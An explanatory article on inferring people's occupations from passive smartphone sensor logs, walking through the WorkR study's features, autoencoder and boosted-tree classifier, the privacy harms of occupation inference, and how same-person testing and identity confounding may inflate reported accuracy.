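# Inferring a person's occupation and other traits from passive smartphone data, and the privacy harms

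## What does a phone record without being asked, and what does it mean to infer a trait from it?

In passive sensing, a phone logs its sensor readings and how it is used, without any action by the owner. A phone in a coat pocket can record that the person carrying it is walking, that the room is loud, that twenty other devices are nearby and that the screen has been off for an hour. Health researchers and statistical offices use these logs because people carry their phones for most of the day, and because the logs don't depend on people remembering what they did or being willing to disclose it.

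Attribute inference means using a model to guess a trait that a person did not state. The model learns patterns from the logs of people whose trait the researchers already know, then applies them to someone else. The guess is always indirect. In *Digital Measurement of Subjective Experiences in Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias (AD/ADRD)*, Depp, Holden and Granholm (2025) stress that a sensor reading is only a proxy for feelings such as sadness or loneliness, and the same is true for a job. No component of a phone measures occupation, but work fills much of the day and affects how a person moves, what sounds surround them and who is nearby.

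### The data streams

The accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes of the phone, in metres per second squared. Inside the chip, a speck of silicon sits on tiny springs, and a circuit converts its displacement into a number. Gravity also displaces the silicon, so the accelerometer reads 9.81 when the phone is lying on a table and zero when it is in free fall, according to *Motion sensors*, a page in Google's Android Developers documentation. A program can use the way gravity divides among the three axes to work out whether the phone is lying flat or standing upright in a pocket. Each footstep also adds a jolt to the readings.

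*Distributed network of smartphone sensors* (2025), a test of phones as instruments for fieldwork, found that these chips take about 400 readings a second. Google's operating system, Android, passes on at most 200 a second to apps written for version 12 or later, unless the app declares a special permission, according to Android Developers. Research apps usually take fewer to save battery. Zeni, Bison and colleagues (2020), in *Improving time use measurement with personal big data collection*, describe one called i-Log that takes 20 a second by default, which still comes to 1.7 million readings per axis per day.

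i-Log reads three other sensors at the same default rate. The gyroscope measures rotation about the three axes, in radians per second. It reads close to zero on a phone that is not turning, however fast the car around it is going in a straight line. The magnetometer measures the surrounding magnetic field in microtesla. Its ordinary purpose is the compass, but steel furniture and electric motors distort the field, so readings also differ from room to room. The barometer, which fewer phones have, measures air pressure in hectopascals. Near sea level the pressure drops by roughly 0.12 hectopascals for every metre of height, so three floors in a lift change the reading by a little over one hectopascal within a minute, much faster than the weather normally does.

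Android's step count is a running total since the phone last restarted, and it can lag by up to ten seconds. A separate step detector reports each step, normally within two seconds.

A phone's microphone can measure noise without anyone keeping a recording. For *Building a Benchmark for Task Progress in Digital Assistants*, Liono, Trippas and colleagues (2019) built an app that samples sound but stores only summary values, such as the noise level and the power spectrum (how the sound's energy is divided among low and high pitches). They did this partly to protect bystanders, who had not agreed to take part. The stored values can still help distinguish a steady machine hum from a busy room.

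Bluetooth and Wi-Fi scans list the devices and wireless access points within radio range, each with its hardware address and signal strength. i-Log runs both scans about once a minute, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) did the same for *EmoPhone*, a dataset from the phones and wristbands of 282 students in South Korea. The number of Bluetooth devices is a rough measure of how crowded a place is. Access points seldom move, so a phone that detects the same one every weekday is probably in the same building each time. Signal strength can narrow the location down to a room. In one project that *A Survey of Passive Sensing in the Workplace* (Nepal, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) covers, hospital staff carried Bluetooth tags, and the researchers treated each tag as being at the fixed hub that received its strongest signal.

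App and screen logs come from the operating system, not a physical sensor. i-Log records the running app every five seconds and the screen's state whenever it changes. Zhang and colleagues also logged notifications, the times and lengths of calls, and, twice a day, a list of installed apps. In two of their three years, they logged the timing of each keystroke and the type of key (a Korean letter, a digit, a backspace), but not which letter. iPhones restrict access to this kind of data more tightly. The app in *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Cognitive Impairment from Passive Smartphone Sensing* (2025) collects detailed app use and typing data through an Apple framework that is open only to studies Apple has approved.

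A phone estimates its latitude and longitude from satellite signals or from nearby Wi-Fi networks and cell towers, and records them with an estimate of the error. Researchers often use location data. *Passive Sensing of Health Outcomes Through Smartphones* (Trifan, Oliveira and Oliveira, 2019) reviewed 118 health studies and found that 48 used satellite positioning, while six used Bluetooth. How often a phone logs its position depends on the app and the make of phone, so two people with identical days can leave quite different logs. i-Log records location once a minute. The app in *Cross-platform Prediction of Depression Treatment Outcome Using Location Sensory Data on Smartphones* (2025) logged it every ten minutes on Android, but on iPhones only after the owner had moved a set distance, between 50 metres and a mile.

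The logs are also incomplete. Owners can refuse permissions, and since version 9 Android has sent no accelerometer or gyroscope readings to an app in the background unless the app runs a service that shows the owner a standing notice. Some manufacturers also freeze background apps to save power, and Liono and colleagues lost part of their data this way. When Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, tested i-Log in early 2019, 29 of the 95 volunteers who registered never delivered any sensor data. The other 66 produced around 190,000 hours of data in two weeks, summed across all sensors.

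### From logs to features

Zeni and colleagues expect a modern phone to generate about 500 megabytes of such data a day before compression. For most models, researchers cut this raw stream into windows of equal length and compute features for each window. A feature is a number calculated from the raw logs, such as the mean noise level in a 15-minute slot.

*Multilevel neural networks with dual-stage feature fusion for human activity recognition* (2026) describes a widely used teaching example from the University of California, Irvine. Thirty people wore a phone at the waist while they stood, sat, lay down, walked on level ground, and went up and down stairs. The phone took 50 readings a second, which the researchers split into 2.56-second windows of 128 readings per axis, each overlapping the next by half. From each window they computed 561 features, including averages, correlations between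 axes, and the energy at different frequencies.

Two and a half seconds of data are enough to tell walking from sitting, but inferring a job takes longer windows. At 20 readings a second, a 15-minute slot holds 18,000 accelerometer values per axis, which a few numbers (the mean, the spread, the largest and smallest value) can summarize. Zhang and colleagues used slots of 15 and 30 minutes, together with three-hour blocks of the day. Some of their features were themselves inferred from the raw data. They estimated how long each student slept from screen events between 9 p.m. and 2 p.m. the next day, and used the location log to label places as home, work or other.

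In an invented example, a nurse on a day shift carries her phone in her tunic pocket from two to three in the afternoon, and an app reduces the hour to four rows of data.

| Slot | What she is doing | Steps | Mean noise (decibels) | Bluetooth devices | Screen on | Pressure range (hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Medication round | 620 | 58 | 24 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 14:15 | Takes a patient three floors down to X-ray | 540 | 61 | 17 | 0% | 1.2 |
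| 14:30 | Writes notes at the ward computer | 70 | 56 | 26 | 3% | 0.1 |
| 14:45 | Break | 110 | 48 | 8 | 75% | 0.1 |

The phone logs nothing that corresponds to the second column. Everything about nursing has to come out of the numbers to its right.

### How a classifier learns, and how to score it

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, here one row, to one of a fixed set of categories. To train it, researchers need people who have told them their category. The i-Log volunteers, for example, entered their occupation when they registered. The researchers label all of each person's working rows with that person's job, and a program searches for the rule that reproduces these labels with the fewest errors.

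A decision tree is a simple kind of rule made up of a chain of threshold tests. Suppose the labelled people are nurses, programmers and shop assistants. The program might find that rows with more than 300 steps seldom come from programmers, and that among those rows a pressure range above 0.8 hectopascals nearly always means a nurse, since the shops in the sample are all on one floor. The program derives this rule from the sample, and it would fail for a shop assistant who moves between floors in a department store. *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition Using Wearables* (2024), a tutorial, uses a random forest as its basic example. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the training data, and their votes decide the category.

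The small decision tree labels only the 14:15 row of the nurse's hour correctly. It mistakes the medication round for shop work and the other two rows for programming. A better classifier that also uses noise levels and Bluetooth counts may get the 14:00 and 14:30 rows right. It will probably still get the break wrong, because people resting with their phones produce much the same data whatever their job.

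Accuracy is the number of correct guesses divided by the number of all guesses, so the tree scores 25% on this hour and the better classifier 75%. Neither figure means much without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common category. If 60 of every 100 rows in a dataset come from nurses, a program that ignores the sensors and always guesses "nurse" is right 60% of the time. Only accuracy above that baseline can come from the data. *WorkR* (Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which inferred occupation from phone and computer logs, used 3,050 labelled entries in six groups. The largest group had 944 entries, so the baseline is 31%. The baseline rises as the category being detected gets rarer, until accuracy is nearly useless as a measure. If one person in fifty is a nurse, a program that always guesses "not a nurse" is 98% accurate but finds no nurses.

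### Re-identification, attribute disclosure and the removal of names

Privacy can fail in two ways once these rows leave the phone. Re-identification means working out which person an unnamed record belongs to. For example, someone who knows a nurse's street and hospital might look for the one phone that travels between them each day. Attribute disclosure means learning a person's trait from a dataset, with or without finding that person's record. If all the phones in a dataset belong to soldiers from one barracks, anyone who hears that a neighbour's phone is among them learns that the neighbour is a soldier, without knowing which record is the neighbour's. A measure that prevents re-identification may therefore not prevent attribute disclosure.

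Pseudonymised data are records in which codes replace names, so that each person's records remain linked. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues replaced Wi-Fi and Bluetooth addresses in the logs with random codes, shifted each student's longitudes by a fixed secret amount, and ran telephone numbers through a hash function, which turns the same number into the same unreadable string every time. An analyst can still see that a student called one contact nine times. The researchers hold that nobody can recover the original digits. That is too confident unless they mixed in a secret value before hashing, because South Korea has about a hundred million possible mobile numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all and look for matches.

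Anonymised data are records said to be no longer linkable to any person. Most people would accept that a table of the average hourly steps of ten thousand nurses is anonymised. They disagree about whether a file with one row per person and time slot can ever qualify, but such files are often called anonymised. For example, Khaokaew and colleagues call their logs anonymized, though the logs follow individual participants for weeks and include each one's occupation. Zeni and colleagues are more cautious and note that location data make it relatively easy to re-identify people in an anonymised dataset.

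### Why occupation can be sensitive

Inferring someone's occupation can reveal sensitive information, even though most people tell strangers what they do for a living and many publish it. People who state their occupation choose the audience, and for some of them that choice matters a great deal. A soldier may be open about the job at home but hide it when travelling. A judge's profession is public, but linking it to a particular phone can expose the judge's home address and school run. Knowing that someone is a priest or an imam also reveals their religion. Sex workers risk eviction, violence and, in many countries, prosecution if the wrong person finds out what they do.

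People may also have reason to hide work from one party in particular. Khaokaew and colleagues cite a rise in the share of people with more than one job, from 5–6% to 6–7% after the pandemic. Some of those second jobs are unknown to the first employer or to the tax office, but a phone carried to a restaurant kitchen four evenings a week logs the second job as readily as the first. People may also conceal unemployment from a landlord or their own family, but the phone's log shows that the morning journey has stopped and the phone stays within range of the home Wi-Fi. Parental leave, a long illness or a move to working from home can produce much the same log.

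## How can sensor logs be turned into a guess about someone's job?

Khaokaew and colleagues built WorkR, a classifier that sorts people into six occupation groups using logs from their phones and computers. It was right 91.2% of the time, while always guessing the largest group would have been right 31% of the time. They present occupation inference as a new problem, which seems fair, since a 2022 survey of workplace sensing by Nepal and colleagues listed studies that inferred stress, sleep, mood, performance and promotion, but none that inferred a person's job. WorkR combines standard methods that anyone can download, so it is a reasonable guide to what a company with similar data could do.

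### The volunteers and their labels

The data come from a project at RMIT University in Melbourne that Microsoft Research supported. According to the Cruise Research Group's project page, *Microsoft RMIT Cortana Intelligence Institute*, Microsoft's researchers worked with the university on algorithms that used the data to improve Cortana, Microsoft's digital assistant.

*Imagining Future Digital Assistants at Work* (Khaokaew, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 53 people living in Australia, who took part between May 2018 and June 2019, normally for four weeks each. Volunteers needed a full- or part-time job and an Android phone, although only 40 of the 53 described themselves as workers. Each received 600 Australian dollars in four instalments, with the largest at the end to keep people from dropping out. Recruitment was still slow because, even with a university pool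 of more than 1,000 potential participants, Liono and colleagues struggled to find people who had a compatible phone and were available for four weeks in a row.

The phones logged data on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. From 8 a.m. an app also sent an hourly alert with a short survey asking what the volunteer had been doing in the previous hour, what category of task it was, and whether it was work. Volunteers who answered late still reported on the hour before the alert. Once a week a researcher went through a spreadsheet of the answers with each volunteer, asked about gaps, and clarified vague entries such as "rugby", which could mean playing a game or watching one.

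These surveys and interviews supplied the labels. Khaokaew and colleagues kept 3,050 of the 6,321 reported tasks because volunteers had marked them as work and the descriptions matched their main jobs. They then labeled the sensor data from the hours of each task with the group that the volunteer's job belonged to. Only 46 volunteers had enough usable data, meaning more than two weeks of it and readings from every type of sensor.

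| Group | Entries | Share | Examples of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 944 | 31.0% | Structural engineer, book editor, library officer |
| Managers | 849 | 27.8% | Sales manager, start-up founder |
| ICT professionals | 554 | 18.2% | Software developer, security analyst |
| Students | 358 | 11.7% | University student |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 197 | 6.5% | Lab technician, research assistant |
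| Service and sales workers | 148 | 4.9% | Chef, university bartender |

The groups mostly follow the International Standard Classification of Occupations, but the researchers split information technology jobs off from the other professionals and added students. Where a job belongs is partly a matter of judgement. In the 2022 article, Khaokaew and colleagues counted a technical writer, a graphic designer and a job recruiter as technicians, while WorkR counts all three as professionals. WorkR's technician group is mostly assistants and coordinators, and it includes one lab technician's job but no factory or repair work. The service group covers just three job titles, including chef. The chef in the 2022 article filed only 29 task reports in four weeks, the fewest of the 40 workers.

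The researchers chose entries that made the problem easier than it would be in practice. WorkR only had to classify hours that people had already marked as work, whereas a phone without surveys would first have to separate working hours from the rest of the day. The researchers also used only each person's main job, so the study doesn't test whether a model can detect when someone changes roles, even though they argue that an assistant should adapt to such changes. Their opening example is a business consultant who drives for a rideshare company in the evening.

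### Four groups of features

In an earlier study from the same project, *Intelligent Task Recognition* (Liono, Rahaman and colleagues, 2020), the sensing app alternated between 30 seconds of recording and a one-minute pause to save battery. While recording, it took 50 motion readings and one noise reading per second. At those settings, a 15-minute slot contains five minutes of recording, or 15,000 accelerometer readings per axis and 300 noise readings.

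For WorkR, Khaokaew and colleagues moved a 15-minute window along each person's log and reduced every slot to one row of features. They divided the features into four groups:

- **Physical:** statistics from the accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer, the number of steps, and the number of places visited.
- **App use:** the share of time spent in each category of app, such as communication or shopping, and the share of the slot with the screen on.
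- **Social and environmental:** the mean, highest and lowest noise level, the number of Bluetooth devices and Wi-Fi access points nearby, and statistics on air pressure.
- **Time:** the weekday and the hour.

The statistics for each motion sensor and the barometer were the mean, median, standard deviation, maximum, minimum, interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the readings) and root mean square. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared reading, so strong shaking raises it even when movements in opposite directions cancel out in the mean.

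The researchers gave each day of the week its own column, with a 1 in the column for the right day and a 0 in the others. They did the same for the hours. Numbering the days from one to seven would have implied that Friday is five times Monday.

They then scaled the other values to run from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If noise in a dataset ranges from 30 to 90 decibels, a reading of 58 scales to (58 − 30) / (90 − 30), or about 0.47. Without scaling, air pressure at around 1,000 hectopascals would outweigh a screen-time share that never exceeds 1. Decision trees don't need scaling, since a threshold test gives the same split on any scale. Scaling matters for neural networks, including the one WorkR uses to produce additional features.

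### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a row of features into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder reconstructs the row from that code. Because the code is shorter than the row, it can't keep every detail, but it can keep patterns that link several features. When someone walks through an office building, for example, the step count, the jolts and the variety of Wi-Fi access points all go up together, and a single number can represent all three. WorkR's code has 20 numbers, which researchers call latent features because no sensor measures them directly.

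Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational version. Here the encoder doesn't produce one fixed code for a row. For each of the 20 dimensions it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program draws the code z at random:

z = μ + σ × ε

where ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The same row therefore gets a slightly different code each time, and the decoder has to reconstruct roughly the same row from all of them. As a result, codes that lie close together come to stand for similar behaviour. Keeping the randomness in ε also lets the program calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the error, which it needs to know in order to train the encoder.

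Training minimises this loss, averaged over all rows:

loss = reconstruction error + ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The reconstruction error measures how far the decoder's row is from the original. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up how far each of the 20 dimensions is from the standard bell curve. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the loss but gives the decoder no information about the row. A dimension with μ = 2 and σ = 1 adds ½ (4 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 2, so training will keep it there only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 2.

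The autoencoder learns from the features alone, without job labels. After training it, Khaokaew and colleagues discard the decoder, run each row through the encoder and append the latent features to the original ones. The longer row then goes to the classifier, which is the first step to use the labels.

### Gradient-boosted trees

The best classifier was a set of decision trees built by boosting. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, whereas the trees in a random forest grow independently. Khaokaew and colleagues used XGBoost, a free boosting program that Chen and Guestrin (2016) describe. XGBoost was already popular in 2015, when it was used in 17 of the 29 winning entries that the competition site Kaggle described on its blog.

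Each tree in XGBoost ends in numbers, not categories. A row passes through the tree's threshold tests to one of its end points, or leaves, and picks up the number stored there. The row's total score is the sum over all k trees:

score(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₖ(x)

With six occupation groups, the program keeps six such totals for each row and converts them into probabilities. It then guesses the group with the highest probability.

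The program looks for trees that make the following quantity small:

total error on the training rows + Σ (γT + ½ λ Σ w²)

The outer sum runs over the trees. T is the number of leaves in a tree, and w is the value stored in a leaf. The researcher chooses γ and λ. The formula penalises trees that have many leaves or large leaf values, since such trees may fit quirks of the training data that won't recur. Trying every possible set of trees would take far too long, so the program leaves the earlier trees as they are and adds whichever branches reduce the total most.

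Once a tree has its shape, the best value for a leaf is

w = −G / (H + λ)

where G adds up the slopes of the error for the rows in that leaf and H adds up the curvatures. Suppose, to simplify, that the only question is whether a row comes from a technician. Ten rows land in one leaf, all from technicians, and the model so far gives each a probability of 50%. With the usual error measure, each row has a slope of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and a curvature of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If λ is 1, the leaf value is 5 / (2.5 + 1), or about 1.43. A leaf with just one such row would get only 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, because λ has more effect when there is less evidence.

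The program then multiplies the leaf value by a fraction, say 0.3, so that no single tree has too much influence. The ten technician rows gain 0.43, which raises their probability from 50% to about 61%, and the next tree starts from that probability. WorkR's trees could be up to six tests deep, so each had at most 64 leaves.

XGBoost can also handle missing data, because for each test it learns a default branch to use when the value is missing. Khaokaew and colleagues nevertheless left out about 2,000 entries, often because a sensor had recorded nothing, and they name models that can handle missing data as future work. XGBoost could have used those rows, so the obstacle was more likely the autoencoder, since an ordinary neural network needs a value for every input.

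### How well it worked

The researchers split each person's data in order of time, using the first 70% to train the model, the next 10% to tune its settings, and the last 20% to test it. A volunteer who completed all 20 weekdays supplied about 14 days of training data and four days of test data. Splitting by date prevents the model from training on one 15-minute slot and getting the next one right simply because little has changed. The model was still tested only on people whose earlier data it had trained on.

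The next table shows XGBoost's results with different inputs. Recall is the share of a group's rows that the classifier labels correctly. The table averages recall over the six groups, so the 148 rows from the service group count as much as the 944 from the professional group.

| Input | Accuracy | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "professional") | 31.0% | 16.7% |
| Time | 30.3% | 17.9% |
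| App use | 40.9% | 32.1% |
| Social and environmental | 59.5% | 53.9% |
| App use, social and environmental | 67.9% | 62.0% |
| Physical | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| Physical, app use, social and environmental | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| All four groups | 89.8% | 86.6% |
| Physical, app use, social and environmental, plus latent features from the same three | 91.2% | 89.9% |

Physical features do nearly all the work. Everything else together, including the autoencoder, raises accuracy from 88.8% to 91.2%.

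The autoencoder itself accounts for about one percentage point of this. If one counts by survey entry, the test set holds around 610 entries, so the gain is about six more correct guesses. Average recall rises more, by almost three points, so the smaller groups probably benefited most. The latent features can't replace the original ones, since accuracy with latent features alone was only 14.5%. The study's text gives 92.7% as its best accuracy, but the results table lists that figure as precision, the share of guesses for a group that are right. The accuracy of that version was also 91.2%.

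Time alone did slightly worse than always guessing the most common job. This is surprising, given that bartenders and software developers keep such different hours. The recording schedule may partly explain this, since the phones logged nothing after 7 p.m. or at weekends, when shift work would have stood out.

The choice of classifier mattered much more than the autoencoder. On the same combined features, a random forest reached 86.2% and a neural network 57.5%. Khaokaew and colleagues attribute this gap to the small dataset. Two older methods, a support vector machine (21.1%) and naive Bayes (25.3%), fell below the majority baseline.

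WorkR's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92% for occupation is oddly high compared with the results of an earlier study. In the 2020 study, Liono and colleagues used much the same kinds of data to infer what people were doing, such as planning, travelling or writing documents. For work tasks, their best models achieved F1 scores of 52% for non-professionals and 39% for professionals. The comparison is loose, because the earlier study had 17 people and about twice as many categories. Still, if a job shows up in the logs through its tasks, those tasks should be at least as easy to infer as the job. One possible explanation is that WorkR partly learned to recognise the 46 people in its data.

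### What set the groups apart

Before training the model, Khaokaew and colleagues compared the groups. Technicians walked the most, taking more than 500 steps in over 40% of their hours, against 10 to 20% in the other groups. They also tended to work in noisier places.

Service and sales workers also had noisy surroundings, but fewer Bluetooth devices nearby. Their step counts were low, which is surprising for a group that includes a chef and a bartender. In the weekly interviews, these volunteers said they rarely used their phones at work, so presumably they often left them on a shelf while they were on their feet. A low step count can therefore still help identify a kitchen job, but only because the cook isn't carrying the phone.

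Managers used messaging and social apps such as Slack, Facebook and LinkedIn. Social apps made up 20% of their app use, the highest share of any group. Communication apps made up 19%, less than the 23% among both ICT professionals and service workers. Professionals stood out for shopping apps, at 16%, and students for music, at 8%. Most of these differences are only a few percentage points, and shopping has little to do with an editor's job, so it isn't surprising that app use alone gave just 40.9%.

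The groups also overlapped in the tasks they reported. The researchers counted how often each group reported each kind of task and compared the profiles. Some pairs of groups were moderately similar, and others differed markedly. Timing helped distinguish a few groups, since students and service workers often did their paperwork in the evening, while the others tended to do it in the afternoon.

None of this explains the 88.8% from physical features. Step counts clearly distinguish only the technicians, who supplied 6.5% of the entries. The rest must come mainly from the motion and magnetic readings or the number of places visited, but the published results don't report their contributions separately. A sales manager may well carry a phone differently from a software developer, but two software developers may also differ from each other.

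### The purpose, and the privacy argument

Khaokaew and colleagues want to make digital assistants more useful. They describe a meeting in which a salesperson needs notifications silenced, a manager needs the figures in the presentation checked, a secretary needs the key points logged and a technician needs quick access to specifications. An assistant that knew each person's job could help all four without asking. If someone worked as both a rideshare driver and a consultant, it could also suggest going to the station to find passengers and avoiding the station when driving to a client.

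Khaokaew and colleagues rely mainly on anonymising the dataset to protect privacy. Their 2022 article lists four measures: they randomised locations, hashed identifiers, removed names from the text by hand, and applied k-anonymity, which makes each record match several others on the details that might identify someone. The calendar data contained only the times of each event, the number of attendees and whether the event had a location.

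These measures are meant to protect the volunteers, who had told the researchers their jobs anyway, but they don't protect the people on whom the model is later used. Anonymous training data can't stop an assistant from linking an inferred job to its owner, because the assistant already runs on the owner's account. Keeping the inference on the phone would help the owner. The researchers mention this possibility but say the study doesn't directly address privacy at this stage. For later versions, they suggest synthetic data and federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place.

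The researchers also acknowledge that the dataset is small and covers too few kinds of work to show that the results would generalise, and that different makes of phone collected data unevenly. They plan to gather more data and standardise collection across devices.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on a new group of people. The closest later work, *SensorPersona* (2026), instead uses a large language model to build profiles of people from richer phone sensor data. Its test data consist of 1,580 hours of recordings from 20 people in 17 cities over three months. Besides step counts and Wi-Fi names, the inputs include the content of speech, which WorkR's app deliberately didn't store. A single spoken sentence could reveal someone's job. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) examines what AI can infer from contacts, calendars and photos rather than from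 passive sensing. In one case the AI concluded that a user probably owned a gun or was interested in firearms, because the contacts included a shooting range and a gun club.

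## Does it work on people the model has never seen?

Khaokaew and colleagues trained WorkR on earlier days of data from 46 people and tested it on the last days of data from the same people. This is a same-person test. An unseen-person test uses only people who supplied no training data. An advertiser or an employer would mostly want to guess the jobs of people who never told a researcher what they do, so only an unseen-person test shows how often such a guess would be right.

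Testing a model on the same people it was trained on is sometimes appropriate. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that a test should match how the model will be used. A model that forecasts a known patient's condition next month should be tested on that patient's later data, while a model that diagnoses new patients should be tested on new patients. WorkR's split by date suits forecasting, but a person's main job seldom changes within four weeks, and the training labels already contain it. A digital assistant that has labelled data from its user therefore doesn't need to infer the user's job. The inference is useful only for new users, and WorkR's test didn't include any.

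### How a model can look up a job

Khaokaew and colleagues' training and test data share no time slots but do share people, although their paper says the split prevents any overlap of information. In an invented example, four volunteers keep their phones on their desks, and the only feature is average magnetic field strength.

| Volunteer | Job | Magnetic field (microtesla) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Manager | 38 |
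| B | Developer | 44 |
| C | Manager | 51 |
| D | Developer | 57 |

The differences in the readings come from the steel in the desks and small errors in each phone's sensor, not from the jobs. A decision tree can still fit them perfectly by predicting "manager" for readings below 41 or between 47.5 and 54, and "developer" otherwise. It scores 100% on the volunteers' later days because their desks and phones are the same. But for a new manager whose desk gives a reading of 45, it predicts "developer". If managers and developers were equally common among new people, the tree would be right about half the time.

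WorkR had 46 people and many more features for telling them apart, including the number of Wi-Fi access points in the building and the way each person walks. Even one of its decision trees could have a separate leaf for each volunteer. The physical features alone reached 88.8%, and they include the magnetometer and motion statistics that would be most useful for recognising a particular phone or its owner.

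Nobody knows how much of WorkR's score comes from recognizing individual people, because the study's design can't separate that from detecting their occupation. The groups did differ in ways that plausibly reflect their work, such as how much technicians walked, but a classifier can use both kinds of pattern at once.

### Identity confounding

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) call this problem identity confounding in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, and they devised a check for it that needs no new volunteers. Researchers shuffle the labels among the people, keeping one label for all of a person's records, then train and test as before. The shuffled labels have no connection to the trait, so if the scores are still clearly better than guessing, the classifier must be recognising people.

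They tried this on phone recordings made by people with and without Parkinson's disease. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5. With voice recordings from 22 people, the classifier reached an AUC of around 0.95 with shuffled labels. It did no better with the real labels, so it had learned little or nothing about the disease. A second classifier, based on how people tapped on the screen, did better with the real labels than with nearly all the shuffled ones.

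The shuffled voice scores fell when the group grew to 42 people and then to 240. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling more people apart, though the larger groups also included people with far fewer recordings each, which may have contributed. By this standard, 46 people is a small group. Khaokaew and colleagues report no such check, but they could run one on their existing data by shuffling the six job groups among the volunteers. If the model scored 85% with shuffled labels, the 91.2% would mean little, but if it scored close to the baseline, recognition couldn't explain the result.

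A study of autism shows that a classifier's ability to recognize individuals can hide a real but weaker signal. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) recorded 1,600 hand movements from 40 children, half of them autistic, as they reached for a bottle. When tested on the same children it was trained on, the classifier separated the two groups perfectly, even with only four children. It could also identify every child perfectly. On children it had never seen, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The hand movements did contain information about autism, but the perfect score could not be used to measure how much.

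When Cavallo and colleagues chose the classifier's settings using children in its training data, its accuracy on new children dropped to 58%, which was not reliably better than chance. WorkR's settings were those that worked best on other data from the same volunteers, so they may be better suited to recognizing those volunteers than to classifying new people.

Saeb and colleagues used a simulation to find out when the two tests disagree. They generated each reading from this formula:

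y = aβ + bu + cv + dε

β is +1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person, so a sets how strongly the disease shows. The random number u is fixed for each person and feature, like a habitual walking speed, while v changes with every record. The last term is small. When b was large, people differed a lot for reasons unrelated to the disease. With few people, this hardly affected the error in the test that mixed everyone's records, because the training data already included records with each person's u, but the error on unseen people rose steeply. Saeb and colleagues then tried the trained classifiers on ten new simulated people, and the unseen-person test had predicted the result much better than the mixed test. The gap narrowed as the number of people rose from four to 32, but didn't close.

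They also found a gap in real data, using a University of California teaching dataset of 30 people. The error was about 2% when each person's records appeared in both the training and test data, and about 7% when they didn't. Overlapping windows can widen the gap because neighbouring rows then share some raw data. *How Validation Methodology Influences Human Activity Recognition Mobile Systems* (2022) cites an experiment in which putting the same people in both sets raised scores by about 10%, or 16% with overlapping windows. WorkR splits its data by date, which mostly avoids the overlap problem.

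*One Small Step for a Man* (2015) is a closer comparison for inferring a trait. Researchers guessed the gender, height and age group of 26 people from the motion of a single step. The sensors were strapped to the body, and all 26 people had back pain. The following table shows the results from the chest sensor and the results of the other two studies.

| Study | People | Guess | Same people in training and test | Unseen people |
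|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeb and colleagues | 30 | Six activities | 98% | 93% |
| *One Small Step for a Man* | 26 | Gender | 92.6% | 85.5% |
| *One Small Step for a Man* | 26 | Three age groups | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Cavallo and colleagues | 40 | Autism | 100% | 75% |

The drop is smallest for activities, which everyone in the sample performs, so recognising a person doesn't reveal which one they are doing. A job, like an age group, stays the same throughout the study, so recognising the person can reveal it.

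The same-person studies in this table mixed records at random, whereas WorkR kept them in chronological order. This makes WorkR's test somewhat harder, because a person's routine can change between the second and fourth weeks. But it doesn't remove identity confounding, since people normally keep the same phone, workplace and gait for a month.

Many studies test a model on people whose data also helped train it. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 articles that used phones or wearable sensors to predict a clinical outcome, and 28 of them did this. Among the articles that gave usable accuracies, the median error was 5.6% for those that tested on people from the training data and 13.0% for those that tested on new people. The articles studied different conditions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the experiments. Other researchers cited the articles with flawed tests about as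 often as the rest.

### Is splitting by person enough?

Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, disagree about the remedy. Little argues that splitting by person can make a classifier look worse than it is. If each person's data look very different from everyone else's, leaving someone out may remove a part of the pattern that appears in no one else's data. He also points out that splitting by person leaves other confounds in place. For example, if the patients in a study are older than the healthy volunteers, a classifier can do well on people it has never seen by detecting age.

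Varoquaux replies that a method meant for new patients has to be tested on new patients. This seems clearly right for guessing strangers' jobs. If the training data lack a pattern, the model will also lack it when used on strangers, so the low score accurately predicts how that model would do. The score may underestimate a model trained on thousands of people, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues also recommend adding people to address the problem. In their data, though, missing patterns alone could not explain the gap between the two tests.

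Little's point about other confounds matters for occupation. Suppose a study recruits six developers from one company. A classifier trained on five of them could learn to recognise the company's building and then correctly label the sixth as a developer, although it has never seen that person. It would fail on developers who work elsewhere. To rule this out, researchers would have to put everyone from the same workplace in either the training data or the test data, never both.

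When researchers split the data by person and run the shuffling check, the result can be convincing. *A Multi-Sensor, Multi-Movement Exploratory Study of Motion Tape Strain Data* (2026) classified 20 people by whether they had low back pain, and reached 95% on people left out of training. In 1,000 rounds with shuffled labels, the scores centred on 50% and never exceeded 70%. No one has published a comparable result for inferring occupation from phone sensors.

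### Employment status in the Nokia data

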